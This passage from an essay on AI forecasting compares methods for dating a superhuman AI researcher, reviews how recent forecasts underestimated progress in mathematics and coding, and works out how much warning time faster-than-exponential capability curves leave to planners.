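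They checked the new date with several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Main model, keeping only simulated runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per point of the ECI continues | July or December 2027 |
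| Anthropic continues to automate research tasks at its recent pace | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's reported gains in productivity continue to grow exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The range is narrow, but the methods are not independent. Most use data from Anthropic, and the main model relies directly on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't check, that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. The same METR report also affected forecasts elsewhere. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other forecasters who revised their dates, along with many sceptics. Agreement among forecasts that changed because of the same report adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

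Keeping only the simulated runs that match the new evidence is a sensible way to update the weights on different curves. But it assumes the model is sound, and the surprising speed-up is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90 percent sure the model's structure was right, and gave a speed-up this large a 4 percent chance if it was right and a 30 percent chance if it was wrong. After the speed-up, the forecaster should be only about 55 percent sure of the structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusions, so their February 2027 date deserves less confidence than the simulated runs alone would support.

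Whether AI is ahead of or behind the original scenario also depends on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By their November estimate, however, AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because AI can start to speed up research before it reaches the benchmark scores the forecasters thought it would need.

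### Which way recent forecasts missed

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, made the largest errors. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

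| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
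| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd explains two of his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On a test where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can be only a few doublings from a high one.

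Forecasting halfway between two trends was reasonable when both were plausible, but it hid the choice between them. Giving a date for each trend, with a weight on each date, would have been more useful, and the forecaster could then have shifted weight to the faster trend as new data came in.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives quite a different picture. By August 2026, it had settled five predictions, and four had missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are much weaker evidence than Todd's collection, but they show that the direction of error depends on whose forecasts we count.

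The forecasts that missed most were about mathematics and programming. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Moving every AI date earlier would therefore be a poor correction. Todd's results justify giving more weight to fast curves for work that a computer can check, and expecting much less change in the economy as a whole.

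His questions also cover one technology over 18 months, during which one change of pace affected many answers at once. The results are good evidence that forecasters reacted too slowly to a change that had already happened, but weaker evidence that they would miss the next change in the same direction.

### What can be predicted beyond a steep stretch

Vinge claimed that more than dates would become uncertain. In his 2005 talk, he described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". In a message that Hanson (1998) quotes in *Singularity*, he gave the reason: superhuman intelligence would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Speed and strangeness are therefore two possible obstacles to prediction, and they affect forecasts in different ways.

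Fast growth alone makes predictions of AI's capability on a given date unreliable. Suppose a forecaster uses the curve on which doublings shorten, but doesn't know whether each doubling takes 9 or 11 percent less time than the last. At 33 months, the 9 percent curve gives a time horizon of about 5,000 work-years, while the 11 percent curve has no value because its asymptote came earlier.

The date when such a curve reaches a given level is easier to predict. The two versions reach a thousand work-years after 31 and 28 months, only about three and a half months apart. If we knew that doublings were shortening by about this much, we could easily date the steep part, but dates are hard to predict mainly because we don't know which kind of curve we are on.

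The order of events is easier to forecast than their dates. A forecaster can be fairly confident about the order when one task includes the other, since any curve that reaches a thousand work-years passes one work-year first, however fast it rises. A forecaster should be much less confident when the tasks are on different scales and only seem to differ in difficulty. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in the same month that its FrontierMath score reached 94 percent.

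The future can be hard to forecast because it is strange, even if change is slow. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that some things would still be predictable. We might be like ants compared with later intelligences, he wrote, but ants can predict some of what people do. One of the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* similarly argues that even a group that "takes off beyond view" would have to secure its necessities and cope with glitches and power failures.

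Physical limits such as the speed of light are the best example, because they apply no matter who builds the machine. But they are too far away to help a planner judge whether to expect a thousand work-years in 2029 or 2037.

Conditional forecasts can be more useful. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In the worked example, the curve will take about 12 months to go from one work-year to a thousand if each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last, and three years if all doublings take the same time. Both forecasts still hold if the whole curve starts six months late, and a government could prepare a different plan for each.

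Vinge's claim is therefore too broad if it covers everything beyond a steep stretch of the curve, but it is right about much of what people want to know. Exact dates, capabilities in a particular year and the details of new inventions mostly can't be predicted. His forecast range of 2005 to 2030 is consistent with his view, because it stops where he thinks prediction fails.

### How much warning is left

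A forecast is useful only if it leaves time to act. Vinge compared the signs before a hard takeoff to those before an avalanche or an earthquake. On a curve where each doubling takes less time than the last, warning time shrinks less dramatically and in a way we can calculate.

Suppose an agency wants a year's notice before AI's time horizon reaches a threshold. It assumes the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, so it decides to act when the horizon reaches a tenth of the threshold. If each doubling in fact takes 10 percent less time than the last, the agency will get less than a year's notice.

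| Threshold | Level at which the agency acts | Warning if doublings are equal | Warning if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | About 200 hours | 12 months | 8 months |
| A thousand work-years | About 100 work-years | 12 months | Less than 3 months |

To be sure of a full year before each threshold on the faster curve, the agency would have to act at about 77 hours for the first and at about one work-year for the second. If doublings turn out to be equal, this would be too early, since a thousand work-years would still be three years away at one work-year. Preparations that take few resources, such as drafting a law, can reasonably start at the lower level, while those that take many can wait for more evidence.

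This is also why forecasters propose updating often. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year-old forecast is more than three doublings out of date. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned quarterly updates, about one per doubling, and listed the reasons for each change. The reasons matter because the curves in the worked example differ by only a few hours after six months. A forecaster who moves the date after every new model, without saying which weight changed and why, may only be reacting to noise.

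AI is making it cheaper to update forecasts often. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, whereas a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters do on conditional and other unusual questions, and a forecast of accelerating AI is both conditional and unusual.

Better data from AI companies would help more than additional forecasts. One proposal is for companies to report generation times, meaning the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. Release dates are a poor substitute because the delay between training and release varies. titotal mentions a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its pretraining, while the gap for xAI's Grok 3 was one month. If two models finish training 24 months apart and the delay before release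 falls from seven months to one, their release dates are only 18 months apart, which makes progress look a third faster than it was.

Generation times also help in choosing a curve, because growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if the rounds of research keep getting shorter. A forecaster could see a drop from six months to three as soon as one shorter round ended, whereas the time horizons in the worked example take about 18 months to separate clearly.
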